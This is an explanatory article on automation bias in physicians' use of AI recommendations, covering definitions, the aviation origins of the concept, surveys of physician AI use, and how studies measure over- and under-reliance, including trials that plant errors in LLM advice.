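# Automation bias in physicians' responses to AI recommendations

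## What automation bias is and where physicians meet AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, and so to repeat its errors. In medicine, the term covers physicians who follow a computer's advice even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it, and physicians who miss something because the computer did not flag it. Psychologists first described the tendency in aviation. It now matters in hospitals and clinics because AI systems prepare much of what physicians used to write or work out themselves, and physicians must find the mistakes. Many of these systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and produce fluent answers, summaries and drafts.

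In an invented case, a 67-year-old woman who takes apixaban, a blood thinner, writes to her family physician that she has felt tired for three weeks. The physician opens the message and finds three pieces of AI output. The first is a summary of her record, which lists the apixaban, a normal thyroid test from last week, and haemoglobin values of 13.2 grams per decilitre in April and 11.0 last week. Haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, falls when a patient bleeds. The second is a draft reply that asks whether her stools have turned black, a sign of bleeding in the gut, and offers an appointment the next day. The third is a suggested order for a thyroid test, already filled in and ready to sign. The summary is accurate and the reply is sensible, but the order is wrong because she had that test last week. She needs a search for bleeding, starting with a repeat blood count.

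A commission error is doing something wrong because the AI recommended it, such as signing an order for a needless thyroid test. An omission error is failing to do or notice something because the AI did not mention it, such as never ordering a blood count that the patient needs. The needless thyroid test does little harm, but the missed blood count could do a great deal. Only the commission error leaves a signed order that someone can audit. One bad suggestion can cause both errors at once.

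Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer or figure one has seen. Suppose the physician declines the repeat test but, still thinking about the thyroid, spends the next five minutes asking about weight gain and cold hands. Framing is the effect of wording, order or emphasis on a decision when the facts are the same. The summary could describe the haemoglobin as "11.0, slightly low" or as "down 2.2 since April". The second sounds much more like bleeding, but both are true, so a physician who checks the first against the record will find nothing to correct.

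Over-reliance is following wrong advice, as in signing the thyroid order. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, as when the physician, annoyed by the thyroid suggestion, also deletes the draft reply and sends two lines without the question about black stools. Training that only taught physicians to distrust software would replace over-reliance with under-reliance. The goal is calibrated reliance, which here means keeping the summary and the reply and replacing the order. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the habit behind calibrated reliance. The clinician forms hypotheses before consulting the system, treats the output as one item of evidence, and verifies any disagreement. At the other end of the continuum Sánchez proposes, the clinician anchors on the output and settles disagreements by deferring to it. Nobody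 has yet sorted real clinicians along this continuum.

A physician's error counts as automation bias only if the software's advice changed the decision. A physician who wrongly orders a thyroid test that the software recommended, but would have ordered it anyway, has made an ordinary mistake. Showing that the advice changed the decision requires a comparison with physicians who received no advice or correct advice.

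### From the cockpit to the clinic

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the concept of automation bias in the 1990s and divided it into omission and commission errors. In their experiments, pilots flew a simulator and students did a simpler flight task, both with an automated aid that was usually right. At planned moments, the aid failed to flag an event or gave a prompt that the other instruments contradicted. Although the correct information was always available, participants missed events that the aid had not flagged (omission errors) and acted on false prompts (commission errors). Later trials with physicians used the same design, planting an error in the advice and giving physicians the means to catch it.

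In 2012, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published a systematic review of automation bias research for medicine. It focused on clinical decision support, software that gives advice about a particular patient, but also drew on studies from other fields. They found that decision support mostly improved overall performance, but wrong advice led some users to abandon their own correct answers. They listed heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure among the conditions that make the bias more likely. The systems they reviewed predate LLMs and mostly produced alerts, marks on images or short recommendations, so the findings apply only by analogy to a page of fluent prose from an LLM.

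### Why physicians might stop checking

Limited attention is the simplest explanation for automation bias. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the bias as a particular risk under time pressure or high workload. Working memory holds about four chunks of information, as Sánchez notes, and vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and a heavy caseload. The case of the tired patient on apixaban involves five facts (the symptom, the drug, the thyroid result and two haemoglobin values), and her message is one of many in a full inbox.

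Checking also takes effort. To verify a summary thoroughly, a physician has to open the notes that the summary was supposed to replace. AHRQ points out that hospitals often introduce AI to lighten the mental load, but clinicians may have to review its output less carefully to get that benefit. Some loss of checking is therefore expected from the start, and the practical question is which checks a physician can safely drop.

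A tool's reliability makes automation bias worse. AHRQ uses the term automation complacency for poor monitoring of automated systems, especially highly reliable ones, and notes that clinicians may grow less vigilant when a model rarely errs. Suppose a drafting tool makes one serious mistake in 200 replies and a physician handles 20 replies a day. The physician meets a serious mistake about once in ten working days, after some 200 checks that mostly found nothing. If the error rate were halved, that would become about once in 20 working days. Patients may still be better off with the more accurate tool, but a less vigilant physician catches a smaller share of the errors that remain.

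The last of the usual explanations is shared responsibility. A physician may treat the software as a colleague who has already checked the case, and so feel less need to check it themselves. According to *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), a report that the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) prepared for a meeting of the American Medical Association (AMA), legal and professional standards still hold the physician responsible for the decision, even when AI has shaped it before any formal review.

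The evidence for these causes is uneven. Experiments on workload and reliability go back the furthest, though many were done outside medicine. Responsibility has been tested directly at least once. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, participants who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. The experiment also linked omission errors to lapses of vigilance, and commission errors to neglecting contrary information and believing the aid was more likely to be right. If this holds for physicians, the two kinds of error may need different remedies.

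Clinical studies have mostly tested whether wrong advice misleads physicians, and less often examined why. Sánchez describes the evidence of harm as "signals" from single or design-limited studies. In one of these, a trial, physicians trained in AI literacy still followed erroneous advice. This suggests that knowing about the problem gives little protection, though the trial cannot show whether the physicians were inattentive or misplaced their trust in the AI.

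Fluent text may also contribute to automation bias, though this remains a plausible conjecture. A physician can compare an alert with one reading or one image, but an LLM's summary presents true and false statements in the same style, so the style doesn't show which sentences need checking. DiMe describes a related danger in systems that generate hypotheses, suggest tests and propose plans in sequence, where an early error carries forward and yields output that looks coherent but is clinically wrong. Physicians reasonably use coherence to judge a colleague's note, but it is a poor guide to whether this output is correct. A proper test of fluency's effect would put the same error into polished and clumsy versions of a text and count how many physicians caught it in each. Good prose can also help physicians catch errors, as in the case above, where the clear summary exposes the bad order.

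Two related biases can lead to the same mistakes as automation bias. AHRQ lists confirmation bias, in which a clinician checks output less carefully when it matches an existing suspicion, and functional fixedness, in which a plausible suggestion makes it harder to think of less common alternatives. A physician who already suspected a thyroid problem would sign the order for partly different reasons, but the signed order would look the same.

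### Four kinds of output and how they arrive

Physicians can get a suggested diagnosis from software in the imaging system or the electronic record. The software may mark a chest radiograph, or warn that a patient may be developing sepsis without the physician having asked. Physicians can also type findings into a chatbot and ask what might explain them. The chatbot's answer depends on what the physician types, so if the physician doesn't mention that the patient takes apixaban, the list of possible causes may not include bleeding.

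Summaries condense notes, results and letters, and typically appear in a panel of the electronic record. Some systems let the clinician ask questions about the record in ordinary language. DiMe reports that such conversational tools have reached thousands of clinicians and patients at Stanford Health Care. A draft reply appears in the inbox with the patient's message, and the clinician can edit, send or discard it.

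A suggested order is a proposed test, drug, referral or follow-up. If the suggestion appears in the patient's electronic record, the physician may only need to sign it to place the order. If a chatbot suggests a test, the physician has to find it in the ordering system and enter it by hand. The extra minute is inconvenient, but it gives the physician a chance to notice that the patient already has a result from last week.

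Physicians have largely adopted chatbots on their own rather than through their hospitals. The best-documented example is OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinical questions from journals and guidelines. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* summarises a study in the medical journal *JAMA* that counted 355 monthly active users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026. According to Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), NYU Langone, a New York health system, formally integrated the platform only after its clinicians had started using it on their own. General chatbots are common too. Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* reports on a survey of 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries, which the scientific publisher Elsevier ran between December 2025 and February 2026.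 It found that 49% used AI for work. Of those users, 56% used general tools such as ChatGPT frequently or always, and 34% used tools built for clinical use that often, up from 22% a year earlier. A hospital that reviews only the AI in its own record system will therefore miss much of the AI advice its physicians read.

### How many physicians use each kind

The most detailed US figures come from the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and early February 2026. Of these, 1,342 answered the question about which AI uses they had built into their practice. If physicians considered a use relevant to their work, the survey also asked when they expected to start it.

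| Kind of output | Using it, 2024 | Using it, 2026 | Using it or expecting to by the end of 2026, among those who find it relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart summary | 12% | 28% | 64% |
| Draft reply to a patient's message | 9% | 19% | 50% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% | 45% |
| Suggested order | no figure | no figure | no figure |

The most common use was summarizing medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. The AMA press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* states that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, but this figure combines the 72% who named at least one use with 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. That uncertainty matters for safety because a physician who does not know that AI wrote a summary has no particular reason to check it as AI output.

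Other surveys give different numbers, partly because their questions differ. Doximity, a professional network for US clinicians, found 63% of its physician respondents using AI in January 2026, up from 47% the previous April, according to TechTarget's *Survey*. By November more than half were using it daily, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*. In a West Health-Gallup survey of 1,007 clinicians, 89% had used AI for work in the past year, but only 20% had any formal training in it, according to Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*. Among primary care doctors, 47% had used it to summarise or retrieve information from medical records. The AMA's figure for chart summaries is lower, at 28%, but it comes from an earlier survey and is for a narrower task across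 all specialties.

These counts omit suggested orders, the AI output closest to a change in care. The nearest US evidence is the OpenEvidence study, which covered 271 million queries from 952,008 clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians. Three of its co-authors work for OpenEvidence. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that 33.1% of physicians' queries concerned treatment and management, against 13.9% for diagnosis, though a question about treatment is not the same as a filled-in order. About 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics, where a surgeon is presumably less able to spot a wrong answer. The one figure on choosing tests comes from a commercial poll of 650 Russian doctors, reported in Sostav's *75% врачей в России используют ИИ в работе*. In that poll, 31% used AI to select examinations, though it is unclear whether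 that is a share of all respondents or only of those who had recently used AI for clinical questions. The poll also found that 59% had revised a decision at least once after consulting AI. Some of those revisions will have been corrections and some will have been automation bias, but the poll data don't separate the two.

A physician can sincerely distrust AI tools and still sign the thyroid order at the end of a long day. In Elsevier's survey, only 37% of clinicians called AI tools trustworthy, and only 19% did in the United States.

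## Measuring whether physicians rely too much or too little

Trust ratings do not measure reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, points out that people can report high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them. To learn what physicians do when the advice is wrong, researchers have to record the physicians' decisions.

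### Recording the answer before and after the advice

In most experiments, the physician reads a case and records an answer, sees the AI's advice, and then keeps or changes the answer. The design comes from older research on how people take advice from each other. Psychologists call it the judge-advisor framework because a "judge" hears an "advisor" and then decides (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025). Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used some version of it, though 20 of the 22 tested lay people or crowd workers.

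Suppose a physician reads 100 written cases of tired patients and decides whether each patient needs to be checked for bleeding. The physician's first answer is right in 70 cases, and the AI's advice is right in 85. The cases divide as follows.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 62 | Agreement from the start |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 | Physician adopted right advice |
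| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Physician kept a right answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | Agreement from the start |

In 69 of the cases the physician and the AI agreed from the start. Those cases say nothing about reliance, because a physician who ignored the AI and one who copied it would have given the same final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) leaves such cases out of its reliance measures for this reason. The other 31 cases yield two measures:

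Share of right advice adopted = right advice adopted after a wrong first answer / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice = 15/23 = 65%

Share of right answers kept = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice = 4/8 = 50%

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both would be 100% if reliance were perfectly calibrated.

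The physician finishes with 62 + 15 + 4 = 81 right answers, more than the physician alone (70) but fewer than the AI alone (85). Perfectly calibrated reliance would have scored 93, losing only the seven cases that both got wrong. The final score is a bad measure of reliance because a physician who copied the AI every time would have scored 85, beating this physician while giving up all eight of the right answers that the AI contradicted.

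Improving one share can also worsen the other. Suppose that after a warning about AI errors the physician keeps six of the eight right answers instead of four, but adopts right advice in only 12 of the 23 cases instead of 15. Over-reliance has halved, but the score has dropped from 81 to 80. Whether the warning did more good than harm depends on how serious each mistake is, since a missed bleed harms the patient far more than a needless blood count.

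Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before and after seeing an answer from CORA, an LLM-based assistant that cites its sources. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, still below CORA's own 87.5%, calculated from the published counts. Physicians switched to CORA's right answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). They kept their own right answer against wrong advice in 31 of 48 cases (65%) and abandoned it in the other 35%. If they had been unable to tell good advice from bad, they would have switched to right and wrong answers at about the same rate. In the invented example, those rates are 65% and 50%, so that physician is worse at telling the difference.

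### One count, several rates

The physician in the example abandoned four correct answers because of wrong advice. An "automation bias rate" based on those four cases can be 50%, 5.7% or 4%, depending on the denominator.

The physician gave up 4 of the 8 right answers that the AI wrongly contradicted, a rate of 50%. Those 4 answers are 5.7% of the 70 the physician initially got right and 4% of all 100 cases. A hospital estimating total harm might reasonably want the 4%. Measuring how well physicians resist bad advice requires the 50%, because the two lower figures also fall when the AI improves. If the AI contradicted only 4 right answers and the physician still gave up half of them, the rate per 100 cases would drop to 2% with no change in the physician's behaviour.

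Published rates also depend on the denominator. Physicians abandoned 17 right answers after wrong advice from CORA, which can be reported as 35%, 3.3% or 2.3%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of about 7% for pathology experts, but this is 38 reversals divided by all 560 AI-aided readings, so it isn't comparable to the 35%. Researchers also disagree about what to call automation bias. Chanda and colleagues reserve the term for near-total deference and describe their physicians as discriminating. Under the definition used in this field since Mosier and Skitka, abandoning a right answer because of wrong advice is a commission error, even if the physician is discriminating on average.

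Counting every final answer that matches wrong advice inflates the measured rate of overreliance in a different way. In the example, this gives 11 of 15, or 73%, because it includes the seven cases where the physician was already wrong. Raees and Papangelis call this approach the traditional view and found it in ten of the 22 experiments they reviewed.

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in knee radiographs with help from a deliberately imperfect classifier. The students' final answers matched wrong advice in 15.6% of AI-assisted trials, or about 398 times, but students changed a right answer to a wrong one only 59 times. In most of the 398 trials, the student had made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its answer.

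Small samples also make these rates imprecise. Four out of eight is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 84%. Even with 736 decisions, Chanda and colleagues had only 48 in which a correct initial answer was followed by wrong advice, and the confidence interval for the share of those answers kept runs from 51% to 78%. The better the AI, the fewer such cases a study collects, which is one reason experimenters deliberately add errors to the advice.

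### The answer key

All of these rates depend on someone deciding which answers were right. In the students' experiment, Baltay and colleagues scored the decisions first against the labels in a public image repository, and then against the judgement of a panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents. The panel found 23 of the 50 images too ambiguous to label. Measured over-reliance fell from 15.6% with the repository's labels on all 50 images to 7.8% with the panel's labels on the remaining 27. Slightly more than half of the fall came from dropping the ambiguous images, and the rest came from relabelling.

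The students had not changed any of their decisions. We also cannot say that 7.8% is the true figure, because the panel members often disagreed before they met to settle their differences. Students are not clinicians, but an unreliable answer key would distort a study of physicians in the same way. The risk is probably greater for treatment decisions than for reading images, because competent physicians can often defend different treatment plans. A careful study would report its results with and without the disputed cases.

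### When the advice is a number

Some advice is an estimate, such as the chance that a patient has cancer, and a physician can move part of the way towards it. Researchers measure this movement with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If a physician puts a patient's risk at 10% and the AI estimates 30%, staying at 10% gives the AI's advice a weight of 0, moving to 20% gives it 0.5, and adopting 30% gives it 1. Studies of advice typically report a mean weight of about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, so people usually favour their own judgement. Family doctors may be more receptive, at least to a validated tool. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, found that UK GPs gave a cancer risk calculator's estimates about as much weight as their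 own.

Researchers often use a weight of 0.5 on advice as a benchmark. Pálfi and colleagues explain that averaging the two estimates gives the most accurate result when the adviser and the person advised are equally accurate. This is rarely true of an AI and a physician. Physicians should give more than half the weight to an AI that is reliably better than they are, but no weight to one that has misread the record.

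The formula also ignores the patient's real risk. Moving an estimate from 10% to 20% introduces an error if the real risk is 10%, but halves an existing error if it is 30%. The score is 0.5 in both cases, so a study of over-reliance has to report the weight separately for good and bad advice.

The formula also divides by zero when the first estimate equals the advice, so researchers drop those cases. When the two are close, the weight can be absurd. For example, a physician who starts at 10%, sees advice of 11% and settles on 15% gets a weight of 5. Researchers commonly cap such values at 1, which hides that the physician moved past the advice. The mean weight can also mislead. If half the physicians ignore the advice and half adopt it outright, the mean is 0.5, the same as if everyone had moved halfway to the advice. Physicians who ignore the advice need different help from those who adopt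 it outright, so the spread of the weights matters as much as the mean.

The weight of advice does not measure anchoring on the AI, although Rosbach and colleagues interpret it that way, because the first figure in this design is the physician's own. Pálfi and colleagues accordingly list anchoring among the reasons why people give advice too little weight. To test anchoring on the AI's figure, an experiment would have to show that figure first to some physicians and not to others.

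### Which comparison groups a study needs

Physicians who change an answer after seeing advice may have changed it simply because they reconsidered, as people sometimes do when asked the same question twice. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate this effect from CORA's, but their counts give a rough indication of its size. Physicians turned 23 right answers into wrong ones, and CORA was wrong in 17 of those cases. In the other six, physicians abandoned a right answer that CORA had confirmed. Those six are about 1% of the cases in which the physician and CORA were both right at first. When the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, physicians switched to a wrong answer 35% of the time. The rate without any advice is probably above 1%, since agreement discourages people from reconsidering. A control group that answers twice without advice would measure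 that rate directly.

A group that never sees AI advice shows how often physicians go wrong on their own. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) made this comparison without a separate group. Each of 228 physicians managed four to six difficult cases and received AI advice on all but one, chosen at random. Without advice, physicians picked an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. If the study had lacked this comparison, researchers might have blamed the AI for every poor choice in the AI-assisted cases.

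The no-advice group also tests whether physicians try less hard on their first answer when they know help is coming. The students in Baltay and colleagues' experiment attended a separate session without AI, and their accuracy there (60.4% against the repository labels) matched that of their first answers in the AI session. Expecting help made no visible difference to their accuracy, though tired physicians might behave differently.

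Comparing physicians who receive wrong advice with physicians who receive right advice isolates the effect of the error. Both groups see the same screen, read about as much text and spend about as long on the case, so any difference comes from what the advice contains. But this comparison alone can't show that physicians did worse with wrong advice than they would have with none. If physicians score 60 with no advice, 75 with right advice and 65 with advice that contains a planted error, the error lowered scores by ten points, yet physicians still did better than they would have alone, perhaps because the rest of the advice was useful. A trial without a no-advice group would show the ten-point loss but not whether patients would be safer without AI.

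Researchers should also choose at random which cases come with wrong AI advice. Otherwise, the AI's errors tend to fall on hard cases, which physicians also tend to get wrong. In the invented example, the physician's first answer is right in 73% of the cases the AI gets right and 53% of those it gets wrong. Comparing these two sets would confuse the effect of bad advice with the difficulty of the case. By planting errors, researchers can show the same case to different physicians, some with right advice and some with wrong advice.

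The last comparison is between wrong advice from an AI and the same wrong advice from a person. People also follow bad advice from colleagues, so this comparison helps separate automation bias from a general tendency to follow advice. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, humans wrote all the advice, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inaccurate advice lowered participants' accuracy whichever label it had.

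*An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022) found that clinicians gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than another clinician. In the trial, 283 palliative care clinicians estimated whether patients would survive two more weeks. One prognostic algorithm produced all the advice, but half of the clinicians believed it came from another clinician. The mean weight of advice was 0.44 for the "algorithm" and 0.31 for the "clinician". Doctors in the second group thought a nurse had advised them and nurses thought a doctor had, but the gap was 0.13 for both, so professional rank does not explain it. The gap might instead exist because the researchers told the algorithm group that the tool had proved as accurate as a doctor or nurse.

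These results are compatible because Gaube's experiment measured accuracy when the advice was bad, while Bruun's measured how far clinicians moved towards advice from a validated tool. Together they suggest that clinicians may give more weight to advice from a machine, but that much of what looks like automation bias could be ordinary deference to advice. If so, warnings about AI would address only part of the problem.

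### Measuring reliance in live use

In a working clinic, nobody records the physician's first answer, and often nobody knows the right one. A hospital can easily collect the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that physicians sign or send. But this rate is almost useless as evidence of safety, because a high rate can reflect an excellent tool, an inattentive physician, or both. In the example, the physician's final answer matches the AI's in 88 of 100 cases. A perfectly calibrated physician would match it in the 85 cases that the AI gets right and the seven that both get wrong, or 92 in total. A physician who accepted 92 suggestions at random without reading any would have the same acceptance rate, but about 14 of those suggestions would be wrong instead of seven.

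The rate is more informative if it counts only suggestions that contradict the physician, as *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) proposes. In the example, that is 19 of 31, or 61%. Counting this way requires a record of what the physician thought beforehand, which some workflows can supply by having the physician enter a working diagnosis before the software offers its own. Someone must also determine who was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) used follow-up scans to check this. When radiologists had rejected an AI flag for pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) and the patient had a follow-up scan, the radiologist and the AI both called the later scan negative in 65.4% of cases and both called it positive in 30.8%. The 30.8% could include both clots that the radiologist missed the first time and new ones, and only some patients have a second scan.

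For draft replies and other text, the usual measure is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into what the physician sent. It doesn't account for the clinical importance of a change. Adding "do not" before "stop your apixaban" could prevent a stroke, but it counts as a smaller edit than rewriting the greeting. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, measure content instead. They compare a draft, sentence by sentence, with a reply that a clinician wrote independently, and count what the clinician would have to add and delete.

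That independent reply substitutes for the missing first answer. Drafts from three small LLMs without special training covered on average 26% of what clinicians had written, and only 7% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. A difference in wording or emphasis is not necessarily an error, and clinicians also differ from each other. But if physicians send such drafts with few changes, patients are receiving replies quite unlike those the physicians would have written. Seegmiller and colleagues warn that text a clinician leaves unedited may be good or may be a mistake that reached the patient. Their method estimates how much editing a draft needs, and a hospital would still have to compare that with how much editing its physicians do.

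Reading time can show that a physician did not fully check a draft, but it cannot show that they did. Adults read ordinary prose at roughly 240 words a minute, so a physician who sends a 150-word draft after five seconds has not read all of it. A physician who takes four minutes may have checked the record or taken a phone call. Short times can also mislead, because easy cases take less time. When the students read knee radiographs without AI, they made 18.8% of their decisions in under three seconds, disproportionately on easy images. Logs that record whether the physician opened the laboratory result or the original note before signing are more informative.

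The remaining measure is the audit, in which a reviewer compares a sample of AI output with the record. Audits are the only one of these measures that checks directly for errors, but they require large samples when the AI rarely makes mistakes. The drafting tool described earlier makes one serious mistake in 200 replies, so a sample of 100 drafts has a 61% chance of containing none. A reviewer would need about 600 drafts for a 95% chance that at least one contains a serious mistake. Estimating the share of mistakes that physicians catch requires far more drafts. Finding 50 mistakes would take around 10,000 drafts, and if physicians had caught half of those mistakes, the margin of error would still be about 14 percentage points either way.

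The reviewer also has to see both the original draft and the reply that was sent, because a sample of sent replies without mistakes could mean either that physicians caught every mistake or that the drafts had none. Auditing only risky messages, such as those about blood thinners, finds mistakes sooner, but the resulting rate doesn't apply to the whole inbox.

Some systems in live use can reproduce part of the experimental design. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a tool that rates parts of a visit red, yellow or green. The researchers logged its first and final ratings for clinicians who saw the warnings and a group who did not. Among those who saw them, the share of visits that started with a red rating fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Because a red rating reflects only the AI's assessment, the fall could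 in principle mean that clinicians had learned to avoid red ratings without improving care. The researchers therefore also compared rates of clinical error among visits that ended red, yellow and green.

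## Testing physicians with deliberately wrong advice

Because a good AI tool rarely makes serious mistakes, researchers test physicians in trials with planted errors.

### A trial with physicians trained in AI

Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran such a trial with 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025; published in *NEJM AI* in 2026). All 44 had completed 20 hours of training, which few physicians have had, on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

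Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could consult their usual reference sources and recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model available through ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases, and the other 22 to receive unaltered ones. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary of the study in NEJM Clinician.

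According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians listed three possible diagnoses for each case with the findings for and against each one, chose the most likely diagnosis, and proposed up to three next steps. They earned points for each part, so a score of 73% doesn't mean that 73% of patients received the right diagnosis. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from.

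| | Unaltered advice | Errors planted in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Score for the leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These figures, from the preprint, understate the effect of a single error because they average all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points in reasoning scores came entirely from the other three, where it averaged about 23 points. If the physicians who never opened ChatGPT also lost nothing, those who opened it lost about 33 points on those three cases. This estimate is rough because bad advice in one case may also have made physicians suspicious of good advice in the next.

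Scores also varied more in the group with planted errors (standard deviation 30.5 points, against 19.7). This is consistent with some physicians catching an error and others building their whole answer on it.

Random assignment makes it hard to doubt that the errors caused the drop. But as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the 20 hours of training helped, if at all. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or 30. The trial does show that trained physicians remained vulnerable, so training isn't enough as a hospital's only safeguard.

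The trial also had no group without AI advice, so it doesn't show how the 44 physicians would have scored without ChatGPT, or whether advice with errors in half the cases was worse than none. An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, did include such a group. In that trial, 50 physicians worked through complex vignettes with or without GPT-4. The median score was 74% without the model and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The 74% is close to the 73.3% in the Pakistani trial, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the physicians and cases were different, and the first figure is a median and the second a mean.

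The physicians did not record a diagnosis before they saw the advice, so the results cannot distinguish those who abandoned a correct diagnosis from those who had none and accepted the advice. Both groups lose points, although the first needed to keep to their own good judgement and the second needed a better source.

### Wrong AI or wrong information

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu, who study diagnostic reasoning, object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information whatever its source. Physicians might have done just as badly if the same errors had appeared in a textbook or a consultant's letter. Qazi and colleagues planted every error in ChatGPT's recommendations, so their results don't show whether the source mattered.

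Gaube and colleagues found that bad advice did similar harm whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human, which gives the objection some support. But their experiment, *Do as AI say* (2021), used only eight cases, and its sample skewed towards less experienced physicians, who may be readier to follow anyone. By contrast, the palliative care clinicians studied by Bruun and colleagues favoured advice they attributed to an algorithm. The objection is probably right about much of the effect, though perhaps not all of it.

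For a hospital about to give its physicians LLM advice, the objection changes little about the risk, because following a wrong recommendation harms the patient equally whether or not a textbook would have had the same effect. The objection matters more for the remedy. If physicians believe LLMs because they think machines are especially reliable, teaching them how LLMs fail should help. If they believe any competent-looking source when they are unsure, they need a quick way to check the claim against the patient's record or a second source. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, tests a different kind of remedy, but even a remedy that works would not show whether physicians trust LLMs in particular or any source that looks competent.

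A trial that could settle whether wrong advice misleads physicians more when it is attributed to AI would need at least three groups. One would read the planted errors as ChatGPT's advice, another would read the same words as a colleague's, and the third would get no advice. All three would start by recording a diagnosis. If the first two groups did equally badly, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. Comparing them with the third group would show how much the errors had lowered diagnostic accuracy.

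### Whether experience protects

Many hospitals rely on senior physicians to catch what others miss. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested that assumption with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms, in an experiment that Sánchez describes in detail. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

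| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI suggested the wrong category, very experienced radiologists gave the correct one more than twice as often as inexperienced radiologists, but they were still wrong more than half the time. When the AI was right, the accuracy of the most and least experienced radiologists differed by less than three percentage points. A department head who reviewed only the cases that the AI got right would therefore have no way to tell which radiologists could cope with its errors.

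Each drop is measured between readings with right suggestions and readings with wrong ones, so part of it reflects the loss of a helpful hint. An inexperienced radiologist working without AI might have scored well below 79.7%. The table therefore shows how strongly the suggestions steered the readers, but overstates the harm of wrong suggestions compared with reading without AI.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, by contrast, reports that wrong AI results swayed more experienced readers less. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in an artery) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. In some scans the AI had marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced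 readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

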